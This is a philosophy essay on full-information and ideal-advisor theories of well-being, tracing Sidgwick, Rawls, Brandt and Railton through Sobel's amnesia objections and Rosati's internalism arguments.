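# Full-information theories of the good and information that transforms the knower

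## What full-information theories claim and why they appeal to an informed self

Philosophers use "well-being", "welfare" and "a person's good" roughly interchangeably to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it, not how morally she behaves or how useful she is to others. One family of accounts, full-information theories, holds that what is good for a person is what she would want, or would want for herself, if she had all the relevant information, including what the lives open to her would be like. The hypothetical version of her who has that information is her informed self. Henry Sidgwick worked out an early version of the theory in the nineteenth century. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts John Rawls, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and the economist John Harsanyi among its later defenders. He traces part of the inspiration to John Stuart Mill, who proposed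 to settle which of two things is better by asking someone fully acquainted with both.

Full-information theories grew out of the simpler desire theory, which says that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, identifies its main attraction as its fit with internalism about a person's good, the principle that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. It is hard to believe that anyone benefits from things she doesn't care about and never will. The desire theory also appeals to philosophers who want to explain value using only what science describes, since what people want is an ordinary psychological fact.

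### Wants that rest on mistakes

A woman wants to drink from the glass on the table because she thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. This example, from a 2013 article by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 (the pen name of Chris Williamson), is a problem for the simplest desire theory, which implies that drinking would be good for her because she wants to.

One repair is to count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. The woman wants the contents of the glass only as a means to quenching her thirst, so her desire for the bleach doesn't count. Heathwood gives a case that this repair doesn't resolve. A man intensely wants a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, but doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood answers that the pie is good for him in itself and bad for him only overall, because being ill will frustrate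 so many of his other desires. That reply seems fair, and it means that mistakes about consequences don't by themselves force anyone to stop appealing to actual desires.

Mistakes about the wanted thing itself are harder to handle this way. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. He also imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. The problem in this second case is a missing desire, which only tasting the fruit would give him, rather than a fault in the desires he already has.

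The standard response is to replace what a person wants with what she would want if she knew, and vividly appreciated, all the non-evaluative facts. The facts must be non-evaluative because the theory would be circular if the informed self could look up what is good for her. For Sobel, the added information is meant to give the person an accurate understanding of what each option would be like, though philosophers still dispute whether this gives informed wants any authority over actual ones.

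### Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. But people often want what they know to be bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick thinks the drinker has foreseen the bad effects but has not "fore-felt" them, so the knowledge is too weak to deter him. People may also eagerly want something that turns out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating". Sidgwick therefore identifies the desirable with what a person would desire if she thought she could attain it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. Later writers inherited the emotional half of this forecast and struggled with it.

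This definition covers one object at a time. To define a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick has to bring in consequences. He rejects the test of whether a man ever comes to regret an action, because some conduct changes what people want, and a man may contentedly live out "the life of a contented pig, when he might have been something better". Sidgwick instead defines a man's good on the whole as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, all the consequences of every course open to him. The contentment that a way of life would later bring him is only one of the consequences he considers at the time of choice. Sidgwick accepts this definition as intelligible but finds it somewhat paradoxical to say that people commonly mean anything so elaborate. He prefers to say that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony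 with reason.

Nearly a century later, Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, a revision of the 1971 book), he holds that the rational plan for a person is the one she would choose as best serving her deeper desires if she had every relevant fact and had carefully reviewed what living out each plan would be like. Choosing a plan, unlike choosing a single object, partly determines what she will come to want. If she chooses a profession, for example, the work will shape her interests. Rawls has her make that choice from the desires she already has.

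Rawls also distinguishes real from apparent good. If a person does the best she can with poor evidence, Rawls calls her plan subjectively rational, and nobody can fault her for following it. But her real good depends on the plan she would have adopted with full information. That plan is a standard for judging her good, and she need not work it out before acting, because Rawls thinks it rational to stop deliberating once further thought would take more time and effort than it is worth.

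Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced the single act of review with a treatment he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and her desires either survive or die out. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, stresses that the procedure excludes a therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and even induced relaxation. Only facts and logic may change her desires, and according to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, only facts that are relevant and available. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and every other desire is rational. Brandt thus gave a causal account of how information affects desires. He accepted the awkward result that a desire learned so early and so firmly that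 no fact can shift it counts as rational. Sennett objects that this would include the desire of a compulsive eater who knows exactly what he is doing to himself.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turned the informed self into a separate figure. For a person, A, this figure is A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning about means and ends, and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, circumstances and history and of the laws that govern them. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

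Sobel describes subjective theories in general as holding that a thing is good for a person *because* she has the right sort of desire for it. Railton's view is more complex. He holds that facts about Lonnie's constitution, tastes and surroundings make clear liquids good for him. The wishes of Lonnie-Plus are those the facts would produce in someone who grasped them all, so these wishes reveal Lonnie's interest but do not create it.

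### From the informed self to the ideal advisor

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Another example from Muehlhauser and crazy88 shows why. Someone wants to go to a film but doesn't know when it is showing, so looking up the times would be good for her. Her informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. If her good were whatever her informed self wants for itself in its own position, looking them up would not be good for her. Railton makes the same point in a footnote, where he says that A+ presumably wants no more information, because there is none left to have, but might well want more if he were in A's place.

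The remedy is to consult the informed self about the actual person's situation, including that person's ignorance. An informed self consulted in this way is an ideal advisor, a label the philosopher Connie Rosati gave to the theories in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, paraphrases the theories as saying that to ask what is good for me is to ask what my fully informed self would want me to pursue.

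The advisor also helps with a case from James Griffin, which Heathwood quotes. Griffin would want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him, because he hasn't had the training to enjoy it. An advisor can take his untrained palate into account and recommend something else. Griffin's case differs from the filmgoer's because his informed self has acquired a taste, and so differs from him in what he enjoys as well as in what he knows. The filmgoer lacks a fact, and her informed self could want the same evening out as she does.

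The definition also doesn't guarantee that the advisor will be kind. Heathwood imagines one who finds the actual person's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wishes her ill. Stipulating benevolence would be circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, makes the related objection that the advisor must adjust her own wants to fit the actual person, but Railton gives no standard for the adjustment. Much then depends on what the advisor happens to care about once fully informed. Railton anticipated part of this. He warned that giving a person so much information may change the interests one hoped to observe, just as an instrument can disturb what it measures. He thought this called for caution but did not by itself justify scepticism.

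### Three things that "information" can mean

How serious the disturbance is depends on what the person learns, and "full information" covers at least three sorts of thing.

Some of this information is about means, such as that the glass holds bleach, that milk aggravates dehydration, or when the film starts. Someone who learns such a fact usually redirects a want she already had. If a doctor explains dehydration to Lonnie, he still wants to feel better, but he reaches for water.

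Other facts concern what an option consists of. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart may know how to bring the wedding about, but she is mistaken about what the marriage would involve. Learning such facts can extinguish an intrinsic desire, since the marriage would differ from the one she imagined. But a friend could explain them to her, and she would weigh them by what she already cares about, such as companionship or a peaceful home.

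Knowing what it is like to live an option is different from knowing a description of it. Sobel could learn the sugar content of a pineapple and read a good deal about its flavour without finding out whether he would enjoy it. In a similar example from Shemmer, a viewer choosing between two films needs more than information about both and the ability to understand it. She also needs to know how each film would affect her, which only someone who has experienced them could know. Shemmer's fullest statement of the theory before Railton's amendment therefore requires that the person has experienced all the possible lives available to her. The demand behind this requirement is an old one, though the requirement may sound extravagant. Sidgwick's emotional forecast and Rawls's review of what it would be like to carry out each plan both call for knowledge of this kind.

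This knowledge of what lives are like creates the difficulty. Seeing two films leaves a viewer much as she was, but a life spent in a convent or an army, or bringing up five children, would give her new habits of attention, new loyalties and perhaps a new sense of what is ridiculous. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving hard theorems. That self's desire to tackle a difficult problem has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer. Railton can answer that the advisor need not want theorems for the labourer. But it remains unclear whether someone with the mathematician's sensibility would judge the labourer's life by anything the labourer cares about.

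Railton tentatively argued that A+ would at least have definite wants. People have fairly clear ideas of how one new belief would change someone's desires, and a very large change in belief can be a long series of small ones, so it may be possible to extrapolate all the way to A+. This requires that the order of the changes not affect the result, a condition Railton called "a big 'if'". Order doesn't matter for facts about means, such as whether the filmgoer learns the session times before or after the cinema's address. It is much less clear that order doesn't matter for lives, where having lived one may affect how a person experiences the next. Some critics, including Sobel and Rosati, have gone further and doubted that a self informed about every possible life could exist at all. Full-information theories therefore face the question of whether a person can take in all this information and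 still be someone whose wants settle what is good for her.

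## Living every life: Sobel's first kiss and the amnesia model

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the informed self can't learn what each of her possible lives is like, and concludes that the full-information approach is "unworkable". She would have to learn this either from descriptions (the report model) or by living the lives herself (the experiential model). If she lives them, she either remembers the earlier lives while living the later ones or forgets them until the end. Sobel objects to all three options, so a defender of the theory needs to show only that one of them works.

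This matters for consequentialism as well as for theories of self-interest. Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, usually assess how well each person's life goes and then combine those assessments. Sobel thought critics had focused on the second step and paid little attention to the first. Bramble, in a review of *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel's 2016 collection of essays, calls the paper's argument the most serious objection in thirty years to the view that things are good for people because they want them.

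### Learning about lives from descriptions

Under the report model, the informed self receives a description of every life open to her. Reading about a life changes a person far less than living it, so she can keep her present evaluative perspective (the concerns, sensibilities and habits of response from which she judges lives) and use it to judge life in the convent or the army.

Sobel objects that only someone who has experienced certain lives can evaluate them. To invent an example, suppose a sociable woman reads about an enclosed convent where the nuns eat in silence, attend seven services a day and see their families once a month. She imagines the silence as she would feel it tonight, as a deprivation. A nun who has lived there for twenty years may find the same silence companionable. The description can include that fact, and the woman may well believe it, but she has never found silence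 companionable and has to imagine doing so with the sensibility she has now. This objection doesn't require the mind to be non-physical. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, a master's thesis that tries to answer many of these objections, allows that knowledge of what a life is like may be physical information in a special form.

A description also has to take some particular form, a problem the philosopher David Velleman raised for Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). Brandt wanted people to bring the facts to mind as vividly as possible, but people can vividly represent the same facts in different ways, which may move them differently. Suppose a climber is considering a mountain on which one climber in fifty dies. She could picture fifty people at base camp and then forty-nine of them at dinner afterwards, or the same fifty people and then one empty tent. Both pictures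 are vivid and accurate, and neither contains the evaluative language that Brandt excluded, but the first might make her want to climb and the second might make her want to stay at home. Having her picture both doesn't settle the matter, because someone must still decide which comes last and how long she dwells on each.

One could instead give the informed self a better imagination. As Sobel notes, the philosopher David Lewis required the idealised person only to have completely accurate powers of imagination, not to know every true proposition. With such powers, the sociable woman could hear about the convent and know exactly how the silence feels to the nun. But if she knows this because she feels it as the nun does, then imagining the life is much like living it, and imagining one life may alter how she imagines the next. The report model then has the same difficulties as the experiential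 one.

### One life after another

In the serial version of the experiential model, the informed self lives the lives in sequence and remembers each one. Sobel's best-known example against this version concerns first kisses. A person might have her first kiss with any of several people, and the informed self has to know what each of those kisses would be like. But once she has had many kisses, she cannot experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Even if her memory and reasoning are perfect, more information cannot restore her inexperience.

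Campbell gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. If every life open to a person includes 1963, the news will affect her as it should only in the first life she lives, because in all the others she knows it is coming. Going back to check doesn't help either, since she would relive a life already knowing how it ends. Campbell reports that Don Loeb, another critic of the theory, worried that repetition itself might make the informed self bored, bitter or indifferent.

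Effects like these can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, Mara could live in a fishing village or as a touring musician, and has experienced neither life. After living each one, she rates how strongly she wants it from 0 to 100. If she has not lived the other life first, she gives the village 70 and touring 75. If she tours after a lifetime in the village, she misses her neighbours every night and gives touring only 50. If she lives in the village after a lifetime of touring, she finds it slightly dull and gives it 65.

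| Order | Village | Touring | Life she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village first | 70 | 50 | Village |
| Touring first | 65 | 75 | Touring |

Mara gives a higher rating to whichever life she lives first. Averaged over the two orders, her ratings are 67.5 for the village and 62.5 for touring. But the actual Mara would come fresh to whichever life she chose, and her fresh ratings favour touring by 75 to 70. The village has the higher average only because the average includes the misery she would feel as a musician after a lifetime among her neighbours, which the actual Mara will never experience.

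Using only the fresh ratings would still leave a comparison to make, because no single Mara has both. One Mara has come fresh to the village and another to touring, and someone must judge whether a 75 from one means more than a 70 from the other. The problem grows quickly with the number of lives. Ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and in each order Mara comes fresh to only one life.

### Forgetting between lives

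Sobel considers amnesia the most plausible repair. The informed self starts out as the actual person. She lives from the inside one of the lives open to her, without knowing that she is an informed self or that she will live other lives. Amnesia then removes her memory of that life, so she begins the second as she began the first. This repeats until she has lived them all. When the amnesia ends, she remembers every life at once. What she then wants (for the actual person, if she is an ideal advisor) determines what is good for that person. Campbell, who borrows the model, compares it to a series of dreams. Each dream seems real while it lasts, and on waking the dreamer vividly recalls them all and can tell them apart from her waking life.

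This seems to work for living the lives. Mara comes fresh to both the village and touring, and a person can experience any number of kisses as her first. But the amnesia has to remove more than memories in the everyday sense. People who lose their memories often keep their skills and habits, and Mara's settled need for familiar people spoils her tour more than any particular memory does, so the amnesia must remove that need too.

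It's then unclear what should happen when the memories come back. If the old attachments come back with them, Mara has both a villager's need for familiar faces and a musician's restlessness, a combination she wouldn't have had in either life. If they don't, she remembers loving the village but no longer has the attachments that made her love it.

Sobel raises four objections to the informed self that results. How serious they are depends on whether this self is meant to define what is good for a person or to estimate it. Muehlhauser and crazy88, who draw this distinction, think a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a method of estimating only has to be reasonably accurate. The difference is roughly like that between the rules for counting votes and an opinion poll. A poll can be off by two points and still be useful, because the votes settle who has won.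 But if the counting rules produce two winners, the election has no winner until someone changes the rules.

### Conflicting informed selves

People's evaluative perspectives change as they age, so their informed selves may change too. Campbell illustrates this with Susan, who is now fifty. Informing her as she was at five, as she was at twenty and as she is today might produce three selves who want different things for her. Susan at the very end of her life may be the best judge, since she would have the most experience to draw on, but the rest of her life could go in many ways, so there are many possible final Susans.

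Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider the obvious solutions. Picking one Susan over the others looks arbitrary. Combining their wants requires a way to weigh one Susan's strong preference against another's, which is the old problem of comparing desires between people, but within a single life. One could also insist that all the Susans would agree once informed, but that is a large claim and needs an argument.

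In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes cases in which a person will prefer whichever life she ends up living, and others in which she will prefer whichever life she didn't choose. Even if she knew all of this in advance, she would have no stable standard for judging which life is better for her, because the standard depends on which life she chooses.

Sobel's later work suggests a partial answer. According to Bramble, he came to think that a person's reasons for acting depend on her informed concerns at every time in her life, perhaps counting only what she wants at each time for that same time. With that restriction, a childhood wish to drive a fire engine gives a grown woman no reason to drive one. This would settle many disputes between Susan's younger and older selves, since her concerns at five would count only for her life at five. It's less useful for choosing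 a career or deciding whether to have children, because those choices affect which later Susans will exist, and so whose concerns will count.

Campbell avoids the conflict by asking the informed self which life was more satisfying, rather than which one she wants. By "more satisfying" he means that it felt better on the whole. She compares every pair of lives, living both as often as she likes. A life gets two points for each win, one for a tie and none for a loss, and the totals rank the lives. Campbell expects every informed self who has lived the same lives to give the same answers, because the satisfaction is already in the experience and she only has to notice it. He thinks even a lab rat might be able to make such comparisons by pressing levers.

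If he's right about this, he can also answer a second worry of Velleman's. No actual person could know everything unless her psychology changed a great deal, and Velleman writes, in a passage Campbell quotes, that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". Different alterations could produce informed selves with different wants, but the choice of alteration would matter much less if all of those selves gave the same answers.

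Campbell needs the points because two lives can each tie with a third without tying with each other. Suppose the informed self can't tell whether life X or life Y felt better, or whether Y or Z did, but X clearly felt better than Z. X then scores 3, Y 2 and Z 1. This order is correct if the three lives lie on a single scale of satisfaction and she can detect any gap larger than some fixed size *d*. Y is at most *d* below X, while Z is more than *d* below X, so Y is above Z. Y is also at most *d* above Z, while X is more than *d* above Z, so Y is below X.

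That reasoning depends on the single scale. Campbell can assume one because he is measuring only how lives feel from the inside, but people's preferences need not fit on a single scale. If Mara's informed self preferred the village to touring, touring to the convent and the convent to the village, each life would score 2, even though she doesn't regard the three lives as equal.

Campbell acknowledges that his procedure departs from Railton's. The most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and he hopes that most people, once informed, wouldn't want that life for themselves. So his ranking of lives doesn't show what an informed self would want. Campbell calls the procedure an "epistemic model" and says that his account of satisfaction would stand even if the model failed. The procedure estimates how satisfying a life would be, which is only part of a person's good unless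 the quality of her experience is all that matters.

### Remembering a life from a different perspective

Sobel's second objection is that when the amnesia lifts, suddenly recalling a life from a perspective shaped by many others may be very different from living it. The informed self may remember forty kisses that were each her first at the time, but she remembers them as someone who has had all forty.

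Campbell gives a good example in a footnote, although he uses it for a slightly different purpose. Two lives are identical until the final year. In one, a woman remains happily unaware of her husband's affairs, and in the other she finds out. An informed self who remembers both lives can't think of the happy year as the wife did, because she knows about the affairs. Amnesia hid them from her while she was living that life, but she remembers them when she compares the two. Campbell accepts that information will leak between lives in this way, which is one of his reasons for having the informed self rate how satisfying the lives were instead of asking which one she prefers.

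His reply is fairly strong for that task. He gives the informed self a memory that preserves how each moment felt, whatever she came to think of it later. Her own character plays no part while she is living someone's life, so it could distort only her recollection, and she can always live both lives again. She also doesn't have to appreciate both lives fully at the same moment, just as people can compare chocolate ice cream with strawberry without tasting them together.

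The reply is weaker when the question is what she wants. Suppose she remembers exactly how thrilled she was by a kiss at fifteen. The memory doesn't bring back her sense at fifteen of what mattered, so she still has to decide, from the perspective she has at the end, how much that kind of thrill should count in a life.

In his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Development and Defense of a Desire-satisfaction Conception of Well-being*, Anton Tupa argues that a judge could assess a life flawlessly without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. He also doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. The informed self could then learn, as one fact among others, that Mara would be content in the village, and weigh that fact by what she already cares about. Unlike Campbell's procedure, this would defend the definition itself. It would also reopen the first branch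 of Sobel's argument, because if facts about a life are enough, a description can supply them.

Tupa's claim is easy to believe about something like toothache, since nobody needs to have one now to know that a week of it would be bad. It's harder to believe about Sobel's pineapple, because tasting the fruit produces a desire that wasn't there before. Tupa could answer that "you would love it" is also a fact, and that somebody could tell Sobel so. That answer seems good enough for a piece of fruit. But when a life changes the person who lives it, "you would love it" describes how she would feel after the change, and the dispute is about whether those later feelings have any authority over her now.

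Tupa and Campbell also complain that Sobel expects the informed self to be more accurate than people are in their most reliable everyday judgements. The complaint is fair if the informed self is a means of estimating someone's good, since a careful comparison with small errors is better than the guesswork people usually rely on. It does less to defend a theory that defines someone's good by what the informed self wants, because then there is no independent fact for those wants to get roughly right.

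### Going mad

The third objection is that the amnesia process might drive the informed self insane. A defender can stipulate that it doesn't, which may seem harmless because the theory already stipulates that she reasons without fault. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 object that perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for her good would go mad, in which case requiring a sane informed self leaves no informed self at all.

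A hypothetical being needn't have the limits of a human brain, but each extra power makes her less like the person whose good she is meant to settle. If she can contemplate ten thousand childhoods without distress, she may not much mind losing one of them, even though the actual person has only one.

A different remedy is to give the informed self less to hold in mind. Mark Murphy observed in 1999 that Sobel's criticisms target the requirement of *full* information, and that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape them. Sobel himself has moved partly in this direction. In a postscript to the 2016 collection, which Bramble quotes, he says it is no longer clear to him that the theory has to fit so much experience into one consciousness. A series of pairwise comparisons might be enough, and the person would not need to compare every possible future with every other.

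Sobel's comparisons, unlike Campbell's, concern what the person would want, so they could form part of a definition. They would also take much less work, because Campbell's method compares every pair of lives, which requires 45 comparisons for ten lives and 499,500 for a thousand. A shorter series has to rely on chains of preferences. If Mara prefers A to B and B to C, the theorist infers that A is better for her than C.

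The weak point is that Mara has lived a different pair of lives each time she makes a comparison. She may therefore judge A against B from one perspective and B against C from another, so her preferences needn't fit together into a single ranking. The theorist has avoided the overloaded informed self but brought back the problem of conflicting informed selves. Bramble also doubts that such a series of comparisons could yield a tolerably detailed ranking of lives, and he can't tell what made Sobel more hopeful about an idea that already appeared in a footnote of the original paper.

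### Better off dead

Sobel's fourth objection is that the informed self, having known far better lives, might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead than living such a limited life. Sobel compares this to how people might see their own lives after an accident that caused them severe mental damage. The life could be well worth living and might seem unbearable only in comparison with what came before.

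Muehlhauser and crazy88 sensibly add that death is sometimes good for a person, so a theory isn't absurd merely because the informed self might recommend it. The problem is that she would recommend death because the person's life falls far short of other lives, however good it is in absolute terms.

Pairwise comparison doesn't help here, because a ranking has no zero. Ten wonderful lives and ten dreadful ones can produce the same set of totals, so the totals don't show which lives are worth living. Campbell recognises a point at which experience is neither good nor bad on the whole. But he thinks people find it hard to place experiences close to that point, and he builds his ranking on comparisons alone.

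A second suggestion in Sobel's postscript would supply an absolute measure. The theorist could look at each life by itself and work out how far it satisfies the preferences the person has within it. If the answer were 74 per cent, that figure would fix how good the life is for her. Sobel calls such theories "isolatable". They don't require anyone to compare the ordinary life with a better one, so the informed self's disdain for it never arises. They also avoid the problem of her forty first kisses, since nobody has to experience more than one.

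This is another defence of a definition, but it comes close to being a different definition because it drops the informed self who surveys all the possible lives. A person who wants very little could also score very highly, even if her life was much poorer than others she might have led. Bramble also objects, asking how a person's preferences about the way her life is going can be informed enough to carry authority if she knows little about those other lives. A villager who is 90 per cent satisfied might be only 40 per cent satisfied if she knew what touring was like. If she needs that knowledge, the theorist must again choose between describing the life to her and having her live it.

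### Lives that nobody can rank

A defender might accept that the informed self has no verdict on some pairs of lives and deny that this is a fault. Many useful concepts have borderline cases, and a definition of "bald" would be worse if it classified every head as either bald or not bald. Similarly, if some well-informed versions of Mara recommend the village and others recommend touring, perhaps neither life is better for her and the two aren't exactly equal either. This reply rejects Muehlhauser and crazy88's assumption that a definition of a person's good must give a clear answer in every case.

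Someone who takes this position can't also rely on Campbell's points. Suppose that nobody can rank lives X and Y against each other, and that Z is the same as X but with slightly worse weather. X is better than Z, but Y can't be ranked against Z either. If the informed self records a tie for each pair she can't rank, the scores are X 3, Y 2 and Z 1, just as they were when Y lay between the other two. X outscores Y only because the list includes a worse version of X. If the list had included a worse version of Y instead, Y would have won.

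How much the gaps matter depends on which options they leave unranked. Little would be lost if a theory couldn't rank two similar jobs in the same town. But Sobel's examples suggest that the gaps will be widest between lives that would turn a person into very different people, and those include some of the choices she would most like guidance on. Even so, every informed Mara would presumably prefer both the village and touring to forty years in solitary confinement. We can still learn a good deal about what is good for her from a partial ranking, and if a theory of well-being only has to provide that, "unworkable" is too strong.

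Sobel later defended informed desires against other critics, and in 2009 he still thought the informed-desire account was the most plausible one available. King (2019), reviewing *From Valuing to Value*, finds it a little frustrating that the book contains both this defence and the bleak prognosis of 1994. Sobel weighs the advantages of such theories against their disadvantages, and King would have liked to know how much weight Sobel thinks this problem should have.

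## Understanding opposite characters: Rosati's ideal advisor

Sobel's informed self has trouble because there are so many lives to take in. Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, published a year after his paper, describes a difficulty that arises even with two. Norlin illustrates it in his review with two choices. Someone who can't decide between licorice and peach ice cream can try both without changing her tastes. But if she is deciding between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness, in which she makes a point of not noticing how they feel, choosing either one means cultivating certain sensibilities or stifling them.

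Obtuseness can have advantages, even though it sounds like something nobody would choose. Greta, an invented example, tells her friends exactly what is wrong with their cooking, their essays and their boyfriends. She works without distraction and sleeps well because she doesn't dwell on other people's troubles. She could carry on like this and become even less sensitive, or she could learn to notice how her remarks affect people. If she learned, she would have closer friendships, but she would also lie awake over a friend's divorce. A sympathetic Greta would see the obtuse life as lonely, though Greta doesn't feel lonely now and thinks the sympathetic life involves a lot of fuss.

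As Norlin reports Rosati's argument, a normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. The ideal advisor is supposed to overcome this limit on Greta's behalf. Rosati first grants that such an advisor is possible and argues that the advice might have no hold on Greta. She then argues that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent.

### Advice that leaves a person cold

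To understand the downsides of Greta's frankness, the advisor has to know what it is like for a friend to hear, in front of his guests, that he tells the same story every year. She can grasp his discomfort only by empathising with him, which Greta doesn't do. The advisor must therefore have an emotional capacity that Greta lacks, and it will affect what the advisor wants. Having felt the friend's embarrassment, she may want Greta to become gentler. But Greta lacks the feeling that makes gentleness attractive, so the advisor's wish may mean nothing to her. Norlin compares Greta to someone who hates chocolate, and who needn't order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

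The pie analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is. The chocolate lover has a different taste but doesn't know anything extra, whereas Greta's advisor wants gentleness because she has learned something true about the effect of Greta's remarks. Also, an ideal advisor wouldn't order pie for someone who hates it. In the same way, she could warn Greta that her friends will stop calling. Greta likes company, so she could act on that warning without empathy. The argument applies only when the advice concerns the sensibility itself, for instance when the advisor wants Greta to become sympathetic for the sake of an intimacy Greta has never missed.

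Norlin leaves open whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them, calling it an empirical question. The answer probably varies from person to person, which is a problem for a theory meant to define everyone's good. If people must be able to care about what is good for them, then even one possible Greta who still doesn't care what her advisor wants for her after calm reflection is a counterexample.

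Greta might already want to be kinder. People often have ideals they don't live up to, and Rosati uses this fact against full-information theories. She argues that these theories identify a person with her current motivational system, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because her ideals may conflict with that system. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivational system. Suppose Greta is ashamed of having made a friend cry, although the crying itself only puzzled her. Her wish to be different is then one of her motives, and advice to cultivate sympathy would appeal to it. Beaulieu's reply seems right, and it removes the difficulty in this case, but not if Greta's ideal is candour and she thinks of tact as a polite form of lying.

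Rosati also worries that becoming fully informed might leave a person with different motives, so that her informed judgements would lack authority over her. Beaulieu answers that the changes would be beneficial, but this claim needs a standard of benefit. If "beneficial" means good for Greta, the answer is as circular as stipulating a benevolent advisor. If the standard is the advisor's own approval, many changes will pass too easily, since people tend to approve of the outlook they have ended up with. The remaining standard, Greta's present ideals, could sort welcome changes from unwelcome ones without circularity, but much of the advisor's authority would then come from those ideals and not from the information.

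### What a person must be able to care about

The first argument relies on internalism about a person's good. Kelley, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, also calls it the alienation constraint or the resonance constraint, and describes it as requiring that a person actually have a favourable attitude towards whatever is good for her. This is stronger than requiring only that she be able to care about it. Rosati tried to state the requirement exactly in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). Sarch follows her through four versions of it in his dissertation, *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009), which includes an appendix against internalism.

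| Version | Something can be good for Greta only if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple internalism | she is capable of caring about it | It would be enough that she would care about it after a lobotomy |
| Strict internalism | she can care about it without any marked change in her present condition | Her present condition may be an impaired one |
| Stronger internalism | she would care about it for her actual self if she were in appropriate conditions and considering her actual situation as someone about to enter it | It doesn't say which conditions are appropriate |
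| Two-tier internalism | she meets the previous requirement, and in ordinary optimal conditions she would care about what she would want for herself in those appropriate conditions | Sarch argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it |

Greta is in ordinary optimal conditions when she is not asleep, drugged or hypnotised, is thinking calmly and rationally, and isn't overlooking any readily available information. Rosati had already used the phrase "ordinary optimal conditions" in 1995, when she also mentioned freedom from emotional distress. Greta can meet these conditions in everyday life without knowing what other lives are like from the inside.

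Two-tier internalism therefore uses two sets of conditions. The advisor forms her wishes for Greta under idealised conditions, and Greta, on her Sunday morning, either cares about those wishes or doesn't. Sarch shows why the second stage matters by imagining a version of himself indoctrinated by a religious cult. He doesn't care what that man would want for him, so those wants can't determine his good. Full information is a more respectable condition than indoctrination, but it has to pass the same test. If Greta, calm and wide awake, wouldn't care what a perfectly empathetic version of herself wanted for her, then her good can't depend on what that version wants.

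The test can be read in two ways. Greta may care, in a general way, about what she would want if she knew everything. Then she hears that the Greta who knows everything wants her to spend her evenings listening to friends talk about their marriages, and she loses interest. It is unclear whether she still counts as caring about what the advisor wants. If a general interest is enough, full-information theories will pass the test for a great many people, but if she has to care about each piece of advice, they will fail whenever the advice is strange enough to her, even if it is good. Rosati's objection is much stronger on the second reading, but that reading also makes the constraint more demanding, so the constraint needs a stronger defence.

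Rosati offers five arguments for internalism, and Sarch rejects them all. One begins from the idea that a person who sincerely judges something to be good for her normally has at least some inclination to pursue it. Rosati suggests that this would be easier to understand if things could be good for people only when those things could matter to them. Sarch replies convincingly that people are often wrong about what is good for them, and normally feel the inclination anyway. If Greta sincerely but mistakenly thinks that a year-long silent retreat would do her good, she will normally feel some inclination to go. Two-tier internalism can't explain this inclination, because it concerns only things that really are good for her. Believing in two-tier internalism might explain it, but that belief would have the same effect if it were false, and many people have no view on the matter.

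Another argument starts from Rosati's claim that value exists only because there are creatures whom the world can affect. She infers that goodness for a person must consist in some connection with motivation, since the only alternative seems to be a mysterious property outside the natural world. Sarch offers another alternative, that what is good for a person might depend on the characteristic capacities and functions of her species, which are natural facts whether or not they move her. Many people will find this picture of their own good alienating, but rejecting it for that reason relies on the internalist intuition, which the argument was supposed to support.

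Sarch (2011) concludes in *Internalism about a person's good*, the published version of his appendix, that two-tier internalism is false because it is inconsistent with every substantive theory of well-being. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for people in itself, could conflict with it in this way. Hedonism counts pleasure as good for everyone, but an ascetic might, when perfectly calm, be indifferent to the wishes of any version of himself who cared about pleasure. The conflict can't extend to every conceivable theory, since one that defined a person's good by Rosati's two conditions would satisfy them automatically. Such a theory would still have to specify which idealised conditions count when a person would care about the results of several.

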